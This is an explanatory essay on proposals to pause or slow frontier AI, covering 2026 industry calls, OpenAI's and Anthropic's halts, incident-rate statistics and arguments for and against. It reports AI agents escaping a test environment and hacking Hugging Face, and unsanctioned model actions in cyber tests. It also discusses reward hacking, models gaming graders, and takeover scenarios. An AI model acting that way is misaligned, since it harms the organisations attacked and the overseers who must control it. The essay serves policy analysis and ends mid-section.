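# Whether to pause advanced AI, and what falling incident rates can and cannot show

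## What would a pause on advanced AI be, and who has called for one?

A pause on advanced AI is a halt to training or using AI systems above some level of capability, either for a set time or until developers meet stated conditions. Campaigners and researchers have proposed several forms of pause since 2023. In 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies began to argue for at least a slower pace of development. After their models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers, two of those companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, stopped part of their work for some weeks.

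One reply to these proposals is that if people use AI more every year and the harm per use keeps falling, the technology is proving safe and there is no reason to pause. The policy question therefore depends in part on the statistical question of how much a falling rate of AI incidents can show about future danger.

### Frontier models, training and deployment

Most of the proposals concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. GPT-4, for example, was a frontier model when OpenAI released it in March 2023 but is now far behind the frontier.

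A developer trains such a model by adjusting its billions of internal numbers, over weeks or months of computing, until its outputs score well. Early training teaches the model to predict text. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, and whatever behaviour earned a high score is strengthened. Many of those tasks come with tools, so a model may write and run code on real machines during RL training, long before anyone decides whether to release it.

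Deployment is putting a model to use. External deployment means use by customers and the public, and internal deployment means use by the company's own staff and systems. AI companies no longer regard work done before release as harmless to people outside the company. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. It had already ranked internal deployments, along with its frontier RL runs, as its riskiest workloads, because they can combine a capable model with tools, sensitive systems and network access. Internal use is also extensive. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A pause that covered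 only public releases would not stop internal development, testing or use.

### Five proposals

People use "pause" for at least five different things.

| Proposal | What stops | Who stops | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-term pause | Training above a stated level of capability | Every developer, by agreement or under law | A date |
| Conditional pause | Work on a model whose test results cross a danger threshold | The developer of that model, under its own policy or a legal rule | Safeguards that meet a stated standard |
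| Slowdown | Nothing; advances come further apart | The leading developers, preferably together | Nothing has to end; the pace can rise once safety work catches up |
| Indefinite moratorium | The largest training runs, or all work towards superintelligence | Every developer, under government order | A later decision to lift it, sometimes tied to conditions |
| A company's own halt | Whatever the company chooses | One company | The company's own judgement |

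The conditional pause has the longest record inside the companies. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal policy that sorts dangerous capabilities by level, had committed the company to pausing development of a model that reached the "Critical" level. Anthropic once similarly promised to stop training powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them. Because Anthropic had set this condition itself, it could also withdraw it, and did so in a February 2026 update to its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

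A slowdown deliberately reduces the pace of development without stopping it. Headline readers can easily mistake it for a pause, but it is harder to verify. Anyone checking a pause needs to establish whether a training run has stopped, while checking a slowdown requires some measure of how fast development would otherwise have gone. A moratorium can be indefinite without being permanent, since it may have conditions for lifting it but no end date.

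Real cases mix these types. OpenAI itself decided to halt in August 2026. Part of the halt lasted a fixed two weeks, and another part was to last until the company had better evidence about its models.

### The calls, from 2023 to November 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signers asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The laboratories did not stop, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, still thinks they were right not to. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the idea "made little sense back then" because the models of the day could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to any significant degree, and because researchers would have had little to study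 during a pause.

The next prominent call went further. The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute lists among its open letters, demanded a prohibition on developing superintelligence, the usual name for AI that far exceeds human ability in every area. The prohibition would have no time limit and would stay in place until there was both broad scientific consensus that the work would proceed safely and controllably and strong public support.

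In 2026 the calls began to come from inside the industry, and their wording became more cautious. According to Axios, on 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. A cofounder of the company wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier work. Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety* presented this as a call for a slowdown, which is more than the quoted sentence supports.

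The letter "Pacing the Frontier" followed on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The signers, all employees of frontier companies, wrote that their employers might be close to automating AI research, and that AI capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They added that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) described these as tools for slowing development if that ever becomes necessary. As the blogger thezvi stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to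 Pace*, the letter asked for preparation, not a change in the current pace.

The letter had 1,224 signatures the day after publication, and Willison (2026) gave the figure as 1,324 on 2 August. An early tally that thezvi reprinted had 546 signers from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind, about 4% of the three workforces listed on LinkedIn. The signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the letter. But signing did not mean supporting a halt. One OpenAI signer wrote that they opposed any stop, while another, Micah Carroll, thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

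Amodei's September essay was the first of these documents to ask for a change of pace now. Amodei gave two reasons. Since roughly the summer, AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors. And the Hugging Face incident had shown a degree of misalignment (a model's pursuit of aims, or use of means, that its developers or users did not intend) that could be catastrophic in a more capable system. The plan had three steps:

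1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek coordination with authoritarian ones, so far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Elon Musk agreed within hours. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on 12 September that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026), an AFP story in Digital Journal, names Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as another supporter. The heads of four rival developers had therefore publicly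 backed a slowdown, though one well short of a pause.

The US government responded on 29 September, when President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

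By November, the difference between slowing AI development and stopping it had become explicit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation to govern the pace of development but called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", adding that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that anyone could build AI safely. Dan Hendrycks runs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and was a safety adviser to several AI companies until 18 November. Hours after that role ended, he proposed an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs at the DealBook Summit in New York, according to Constantin (2026), in *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*. Narrow systems, such as voice models and DeepMind's protein-structure model AlphaFold, would be exempt. Companies could keep selling access to their existing models, and would spend the pause making them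 more reliable and secure and helping to patch critical infrastructure. Hendrycks said that he used to prefer narrow technical rules, but that the companies had blocked those for years.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in August 2026

Both companies halted some work that summer, and "paused training" overstates what either of them did.

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It reopened a restricted route for executing code fairly soon, then went through the workloads one at a time. On 7 August it concluded that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattack capability, so it required tighter monitoring and the strictest security for any work with Astra.

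On 18 August OpenAI said that it had stopped reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, while staff attacked their own research environments to find weaknesses and extended the monitoring. Its largest planned frontier RL run was still on hold. A significant number of Astra workloads were also on hold until they could move to more secure infrastructure, with priority given to safety and alignment research. Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued, as Forlini noted. It was the first time that OpenAI had stopped any part of development over safety concerns.

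OpenAI gave three reasons: the Hugging Face incident, the preliminary evidence about Astra, and rapid progress in its own research. It wrote that its standards for monitoring, alignment and security had to stay ahead of the risks, and that it wanted time to meet them. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though its post named that incident first. The largest run was to wait for "more evidence of alignment", but OpenAI published no date or measurable standard for restarting it. Its new rules are more exact about small stops. When monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the on-call teams must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

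Anthropic's halt, which the press reported in the first days of September, was narrower than some of the coverage suggested. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, wrote that the company "paused training of unreleased models for several weeks". According to Anthropic's own account, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, the company stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its internal ones too. It also took unreleased models out of the higher-risk RL environments (the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks. By the end of August both kinds of test and most RL were running again, while some high-risk environments awaited manual review or a better monitor. The company did not state what share of its training the higher-risk environments had made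 up. In April, before any of the summer's disclosures, it had also halted one kind of engineering work, though no one reported this as a pause. It froze changes to its RL environments for about a month because it was producing them faster than it could check them, and it had flagged more than 10% of them as faulty.

Neither halt bound any other company. Anthropic distinguishes pacing within one company from pacing across the field, which needs governments and some means of verification. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the halts were a good first step but that the field needed predictable and verifiable pacing instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down". Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, told Axios for *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* that keeping humans in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause" and that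 governments should immediately stop the creation of superhuman autonomous systems.

### The falling-rate argument

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or came close to it, though each database defines this differently. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that labels news stories about AI. Its entry *OpenAI Pauses Astra AI Model Over Autonomous Cyberattack Risks* (2026) classifies the Astra pause as an "incident or hazard", so the monitor lists a precaution alongside the kind of harm it was meant to prevent.

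Exposure is the amount of use in which harm could occur. Analysts can count it in users, messages, tasks or hours, and the choice affects the result. The incident rate is the one divided by the other:

incident rate = incidents ÷ exposure

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI agents cause 40 incidents in 10 million tasks one year and 60 incidents in 30 million tasks the next. The number of incidents has risen by half, but the rate has halved, from four per million tasks to two. An incident count can't be converted to a rate without a measure of exposure, such as the number of tasks. For example, the UK AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests, but calculating a rate would also require the number of test runs.

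The falling-rate argument runs from such figures to a conclusion about policy, in four steps.

1. *Incidents per use are falling.* This is a claim about data, and the test is whether the incident databases, set against figures for use, bear it out.
2. *The fall reflects falling danger.* The rate could also fall because low-risk use grew fastest, or because people noticed and recorded a smaller share of what went wrong. Test scores and monitoring offer a separate check on whether the models themselves are becoming safer, and the history of other industries shows when falling accident rates have been a good guide.
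3. *So deployment is safe.* Here the questions are whether a single rate can stand for the whole risk, including rare and very severe events, how much even a perfect record could prove about the future, and what other evidence would justify deployment.
4. *So no pause is needed.* This turns on the wider cases for and against a pause, on whether anyone could enforce one, and on what should happen when the evidence for safety is missing. It also contains a jump from use to development. The work that OpenAI and Anthropic halted in August was the training and testing of models that no customer had yet used, and a rate that counts only customers' use leaves that work out.

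## What is the case for a pause?

Five arguments make up most of the case for pausing advanced AI. They concern irreversible failures, the unsolved problem of alignment, the current speed of AI research, dangers that testers have not thought of, and the time institutions need to prepare. They support different kinds of pause, and some support much less than a halt to all development.

Each argument also has to explain what a pause would change. Let p₀ be the chance of catastrophe if development continues, p₁ the chance if developers stop for a time and then resume, and L the loss if the catastrophe happens. A pause is worth having when

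(p₀ − p₁) × L > cost of the delay

Suppose, with invented numbers, that p₀ is 10%. If companies stop for a year and then return to the same plans, methods and security, p₁ is also 10%, and the pause has only delayed the danger by a year. If they use the year to bring the chance down to 7%, the pause has removed three percentage points of risk. Opponents of a pause put a high figure on the right-hand side. Supporters have to show that p₁ would be lower than p₀, which a high p₀ alone does not show.

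### Failures that nobody could correct

Most technologies become safer through failure. Something breaks, engineers find out why, and the next version is better. For some AI failures this method may not be available:

1. Some failures of advanced AI would take away people's ability to correct them.
2. People can learn from a failure only if they are still able to act on the lesson.
3. Developers therefore need good evidence of safety before such a failure becomes possible, and should stop if they do not have it.

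The usual example is a takeover by AI systems. In November, Paul Christiano described one at the Hinton Lectures, a Toronto series organised by the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, once led alignment work at OpenAI and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In his description, quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), AI systems pursuing goals would "call the shots", and anyone who wanted to stop them, including Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

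Other points of no return could arrive without any single disaster. A commenter on Marcus (2025), *The best simple argument for Pausing AI?*, gave the example of states that come to depend on AI for their economies or armed forces. These states might be unable to remove it because rivals use it too or because doing without it has become too inconvenient.

One can accept all this and still see no reason to stop today, because irreversible failures may be possible without being likely, and smaller failures may come first and give warning. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company was able to halt work and tighten its controls. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, also assessed the risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk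 from those models was low.

Warnings help only if people have enough time to react between the last tolerable failure and the first irreversible one. Christiano doubts they will. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*) that risk assessment and governance are probably too immature for people to notice when things start to go wrong and respond properly.

This supports a conditional pause, triggered at a capability level well below the one at which failure becomes irreversible. The pause would have to cover internal use as well as public release. By its end, developers would need some way to judge a system's safety before running it at full strength. Otherwise, they would face the same risk when they resumed.

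### High scores and wanted behaviour

The scores that guide reinforcement learning come from a grader, which may be a person, a program or another model. Graders make mistakes, so a model can score well either by doing what its developers wanted or by exploiting those mistakes (reward hacking). Developers cannot tell from the score alone which of these the model has learned. Stronger models are better at finding the mistakes, and nobody has a method that would reliably prevent reward hacking in a system more capable than its graders. Supporters of a pause conclude that developers should not build such a system until such a method exists.

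Christiano made the case for a pause in Toronto. In *'Sock puppets'*, Field (2026) reported the worry that training rewards high scores instead of real help, and that models are learning to game the grading. According to Patel, Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacks to help for the next few generations of models. But he gives none of today's approaches, taken alone, more than a 50% chance of keeping a superintelligence under human control. The remaining hope is that AI systems will work out a solution while rapidly improving themselves, which means relying on systems whose alignment is in doubt.

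In the lectures, he called the risk of an AI takeover within three years high, and "something like a coin flip" if development goes as fast as possible. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) also reported that this figure depends on the companies taking no proactive steps. On the podcast, published on 16 November, he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly higher if developers take no precautions that slow them down. He saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path. The 50% and 10% estimates don't conflict, because they cover different periods and rest on different assumptions about whether anyone slows down.

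Christiano's view is notable because he changed his mind to reach it. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) says he had long believed that AI would take off fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he changed his mind partly because of the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced in about a month, and partly because of METR's study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models. Still, these are one person's judgements, and he said he was giving them as a private citizen.

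The engineering objection is that no organisation has to trust a single model. People do not follow rules reliably either, as another commenter pointed out to Marcus, yet institutions get dependable decisions from them through cross-checks and shared responsibility. Designers could build the same checks around AI. These would work best if the models failed independently. Copies of one model, or models trained in similar ways, may share a fault, and then the model checking the work would miss the other's errors.

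Partial success at alignment could also be dangerous, according to the same discussion. Alignment might become good enough that people are tempted to give models sensitive work, even though nobody can push the remaining chance of failure close to zero. Failures per task would then be rare, but the number of tasks on which a failure could be disastrous would grow.

How long or broad a pause is justified depends on which version of the argument one accepts. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, argued in 2025 that models that broke the rules of chess could not be trusted to obey moral rules, and so should not be used in safety-critical work. His evidence came from OpenAI's o3, a model far behind today's. A commenter replied at the time that this was a reason to keep AI out of high-stakes uses, and perhaps to keep developing it until it could follow rules.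 The commenter was more worried about a system that could follow rules but had no motive to follow ours.

Others in the discussion asked whether AI research and data-centre security were safety-critical uses, because misaligned agents working there could sabotage their successors. If they are, a pause on deployment would restrict much of the companies' own use of AI. Taken in full, the alignment argument supports a conditional pause, or a moratorium on work towards superintelligence, that lasts until researchers have an alignment method that works. A fixed-term pause suits this argument poorly because nobody knows how long the research would take.

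### AI research that speeds itself up

These arguments become more urgent if there is less time to react. Companies now use AI to do AI research. If this produces better models that speed up the research further, models may improve faster than people can test, secure and regulate them. Developers would need to slow the process while they still understand it. Researchers call the extreme case, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help, recursive self-improvement.

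The best evidence about the present speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the method in detail. METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company for eleven weeks from 12 August. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power spent on training, headcount and the company's own use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

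The staff concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence for this comes largely from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

| METR's estimate | Speed relative to March 2024 – October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
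| Growth in index scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same, with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though other factors probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. The gap between 1.9 and 1.4 may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

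Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. This included estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR was able to list what it had seen but could not describe. Midway through the study, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. That check would have helped in assessing the argument from pace, which is partly a claim that safety work is falling behind.

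The danger in the argument comes from compounding. In the simplest version, each doubling of research speed takes the same amount of research as the last. If the first doubling takes twelve months, the next takes six and the one after that three, so infinitely many doublings would fit into two years. Real research would reach some limit first, and people disagree about where. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stressed that METR had observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, and regretted that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

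Karthik Tadepalli has raised the most specific doubt about the cause. In Tadepalli (2026), *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, software progress depends on research labour, human or artificial, and on the computing power available for experiments:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

Doubling labour alone makes progress about 1.46 times as fast, and doubling both labour and compute makes it twice as fast. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments. Once Tadepalli counts this extra compute separately, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. This weakens the case for a runaway loop, since a company cannot double its chips as easily as it can run more copies of a model. But the models are still improving faster, so the time available for checking them is still shrinking. Tadepalli concludes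 that the result favours a form of restraint, namely regulation that limits R&D compute.

Another doubt is about what the models can't yet do. On 20 November METR published an update on the abilities of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse where success was hard to check. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff did not find one of the results useful. Success is also hard to check when choosing what to research, so poor judgement may turn out to limit what the models can do there.

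The acceleration so far has not depended on AI working alone. METR found that AI was not yet able to make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, but it still estimated the acceleration at Anthropic at a factor of about two. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already objected that the company overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI could do the whole job.

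The argument from pace supports a slowdown more directly than a stop, because its aim is to give people time to assess each model before the next one arrives. Hendrycks proposes halting the biggest training runs, but that would achieve only part of this aim, because research agents could keep finding better algorithms in smaller experiments. When the halt ended, developers might then advance in one large step, similar to the "overhang" problem that critics raise about stockpiled hardware. A pause on these grounds would have to cover automated research itself, or the computing power it runs on, to be worthwhile.

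### Dangers that testers have not imagined

Companies test mainly for dangers that somebody has already described, such as help with biological weapons or skill at cyberattacks. A model can pass every one of these tests and still be dangerous in some other way. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he was already worried in 2012 that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, and that for years researchers feared for their careers if they raised the subject. Krueger wants AI development to stop now, and his reasoning comes down to this:

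1. Nobody knows at what level of capability AI becomes uncontrollable, or which abilities would make it so.
2. Progress may be sudden, because the metrics that rise smoothly do not measure what matters and a new method could break the trend.
3. Stopping takes a long time, since the US, China and other countries would have to agree on it.
4. Waiting for clear signs of danger therefore risks stopping too late, and the safe course is to stop at once.

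Krueger explains the first premise by comparing advanced AI to a much stronger chess player. The weaker player can be sure of losing without knowing how, because the stronger player also sees anything the weaker one foresees. He applies the same reasoning to the common reassurances that people could unplug the computer or that a model forgets everything after each conversation. He argues that a capable system could pay or trick someone into giving it what it lacks.

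The argument from unknown dangers could apply to any new technology, and a pause based on it might never end, because no test could show that no such dangers remain. Krueger responds by distinguishing between systems. A program trained only to play Go is probably safe however well it plays, because there is a fairly strong argument that it lacks the abilities needed to do harm. Nobody can make that argument about a general system that is very capable and poorly understood. On this view, a pause could end for any system whose developers could explain why it could not or would not cause a catastrophe. Whether developers should carry that burden of proof is a separate dispute.

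Many safety researchers would wait for a different reason. They think a pause will be most useful later, when there are more advanced models to study and to help with the research. Krueger replies that this plan works only if people know where the danger begins, stop before they reach it, and are still able to stop at that point. He doubts all three, and he thinks stopping is getting harder as companies grow richer and AI becomes more embedded in infrastructure.

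His second and third premises depend on forecasts, but the first has some support from METR's update, whose full title adds that the relevant capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The failed attempt to have models design evaluations is also relevant, because it means people still have to think of new tests. If Krueger is right, the pause has to be general, international and open-ended, and it has to produce an understanding of why a system is safe, because adding more tests would not solve the problem. Of the five arguments, this one requires the most demanding pause and gives the least idea of when it would end.

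### Time for institutions to prepare

Laws, security systems and international agreements take months or years to build. If AI changes faster than that, institutions will meet each new capability with rules and defences made for an older one. Some of the resulting harm would be permanent, so society should hold AI back until its institutions are ready. The commenter who described points of no return listed misalignment as only one of several problems of this kind. AI could destroy a state's ability to retaliate after a nuclear strike, which would tempt its rivals to attack first. It could help a small group carry out a coup with little human support. Economic competition could also gradually move decisions from people to machines without anyone seizing power.

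Company security is the most concrete example. Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. According to Constantin, he said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of the companies' algorithmic work. If a company later found that its newest model was dangerous and held it back, an adversary with the stolen methods could race ahead, and the company would be under pressure to do the same. Christiano thinks better security would take at least months, perhaps six to twelve. He concedes that few people share his view, but thinks a pause is reasonably likely if everyone at the two companies agrees on one.

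Institutions for judging risk are also weak. In the May review, METR agreed that the risk of Anthropic's models automating research to catastrophic effect was very low, but found the company's evidence inadequate to establish it. That evidence included a staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". As Brinsa (2026) pointed out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where its central estimate was just under two and it called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from numbers in that version. A legislator who relied on the public report would have had little idea how close the company was to a factor of 2.

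That number matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic crosses it if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had, because of what it expected from future models.

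The weak point of the argument is that time alone does not build institutions. Governments often act only once a problem is in front of them, and a pause might remove the pressure to act. Supporters can best answer this by naming the work to be done and making its completion the condition for resuming. This suits security well, since the task is fairly clear and someone has roughly estimated how long it would take. It does not suit preparing for gradual disempowerment, because nobody has described what "ready" would look like. A conditional pause of perhaps a year is therefore easy to defend on security grounds, while the broader worries support a slowdown that gives institutions more time at every stage.

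### How far the estimates differ

Some of these arguments depend more on forecasts than others. The case for better security would hold even if superintelligence were ten years away, though it would be less urgent. Christiano's and Krueger's cases for stopping now depend heavily on how soon superintelligence might come and how likely it is to go wrong.

Informed people's estimates of when superintelligence will arrive differ by years. Cotra calculated that a naive extrapolation, with the acceleration compounding, implies superintelligence within a year. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly be near full automation by the end of that year. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) reports that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and also has a section on the many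 sceptics. Some prominent researchers think that current methods are fundamentally limited and will never produce superintelligence.

Forecasts for this year have also been poor. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI research to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3. METR's central estimate for Anthropic was about 2, which suggests that careful people can underestimate AI progress as well as overestimate it.

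Estimates of the danger are harder to compare, because people answer different questions. METR judged the risk from models that existed in July, and Christiano was talking about models that nobody had built yet. Someone can consistently believe that the July risk was low and that the risk over the coming year is 10%. The recent forecasts also aren't independent, because several people revised their forecasts in November after reading the same METR report. Most of them had no access to the evidence that Anthropic had removed from it.

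If the chance of takeover over the period is 10%, a pause could lower it by at most ten percentage points, and if the chance is 1%, by at most one. Even a one-point reduction would justify a considerable delay if a takeover would permanently end human control over the future, but only if the pause does lower the risk. No one has published an estimate of p₁ to compare with Christiano's 10%.

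## What is the case against a pause?

Some opponents of a pause think the risk after one, p₁, would be at least as high as the risk without one, p₀. Others think p₀ is small, or that delay would do far more harm than supporters admit. Some could accept an ideal pause but expect governments to enact a bad one. Six months after GPT-4 came out, the AI researcher Nora Belrose gave the first full statement of several of these objections in *AI pause will likely backfire* (Belrose, 2023).

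### Chips improve while training stops

A long pause could end in a sudden jump in AI capabilities because of what critics call an overhang. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines an overhang as the extent to which leading developers could quickly make their systems more capable if the rules let them, mainly by training with more computing power.

Suppose governments banned new frontier training for ten years but left chip design alone. Belrose assumes that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, as it did between 2006 and 2021:

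2^(10 ÷ 2.5) = 2^4 = 16

After ten years the same budget would buy 16 times as much computation, and after twenty years 256 times. Existing models would get somewhat better during the ban, because cheaper computation would let them draft and check many answers. Once the ban ended, developers could use all the improved hardware at once. Capabilities that would otherwise have arrived over a decade might come much faster, and nobody would have had practice with the intermediate models. Belrose thinks almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from jumps like this.

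The size of the jump depends on the length of the pause and the assumed rate of progress. At Belrose's rate, hardware would improve by a factor of 1.3 after one year and 2.3 after three. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, got a factor of 64 for a three-year pause by assuming three new generations of chips, each four times as good as the last. Neither calculation includes any extra chips companies might buy or better training methods researchers might find during the pause.

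Critics warn of an overhang, in which AI would catch up rapidly once a pause ended, but there is little historical support for this. Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, looked for overhangs in other technologies and found none. One reply on the AI Impacts blog was that most technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, whereas AI may be limited by computing power, which gets cheaper whether or not anyone pauses frontier AI. That distinction is fair, but chips also need data centres to house them. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, the largest data centres usually take several years to build, and a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two. If a pause also stopped this construction, catching up would take years. If construction continued, the extra computing power would be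 available as soon as the pause ended.

The campaign group PauseAI, in *Pausing AI development might go wrong*, would therefore also pause improvements to relevant hardware and to algorithms, though it concedes that algorithms are harder to control because software is harder to trace. Belrose expects governments to leave hardware out of a pause because the same chips have many other uses.

*Against "argument from overhang risk"* points out that people often conflate the claim that a pause does net harm because of the overhang with the weaker claim that it helps less than it seems to. The first claim is true only if the jump in capabilities after the pause undoes more safety than the pause provided. That is plausible for a ten-year ban on training alone, but hard to believe of a one-year pause that also covers data centres.

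### Alignment researchers need models to study

Belrose's other main argument is that a pause would limit the feedback researchers get from models. Nobody gets a complex system right at the first attempt, so researchers observe how a model behaves, choose a correction, apply it and see whether it worked. A pause in 2023 would have confined them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which Belrose thought they could "already align pretty well". Belrose pointed to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had no general system to experiment on and worked mostly on theory. Belrose judged that this work taught them very little and left some misleading ideas behind, and argued that a pause would bring another such "winter".

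No pause took place, so Belrose's case against one was never tested. Amodei agrees with Belrose and thinks researchers would have had little to study during a 2023 pause. Stronger models have since behaved in ways that researchers needed to see, including in the July break-in at Hugging Face.

But the argument is weaker against a pause that starts now. Researchers would be left with models that have escaped a test environment, and nobody thinks those are already aligned well enough. Judging whether alignment has been improving overall requires test scores and monitoring. Feedback also takes time. Belrose expected capabilities to rise gradually, because each increase in computing power brings a smaller gain. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic leaves less time for feedback, though it is not the sudden leap that Belrose feared.

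PauseAI would let regulators approve some training runs, so researchers could learn from larger systems whose safety they could assure. Hendrycks's proposal would keep existing models in use. Neither removes the difficulty entirely, because a safety method that works on today's models may fail on the first one trained after the pause. Developers would have to resume training in small steps to find out whether it does.

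### What delay costs people alive today

About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might prevent most of those deaths. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to publicise its dangers, now compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will die without the operation. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he asks how long we should wait before building it.

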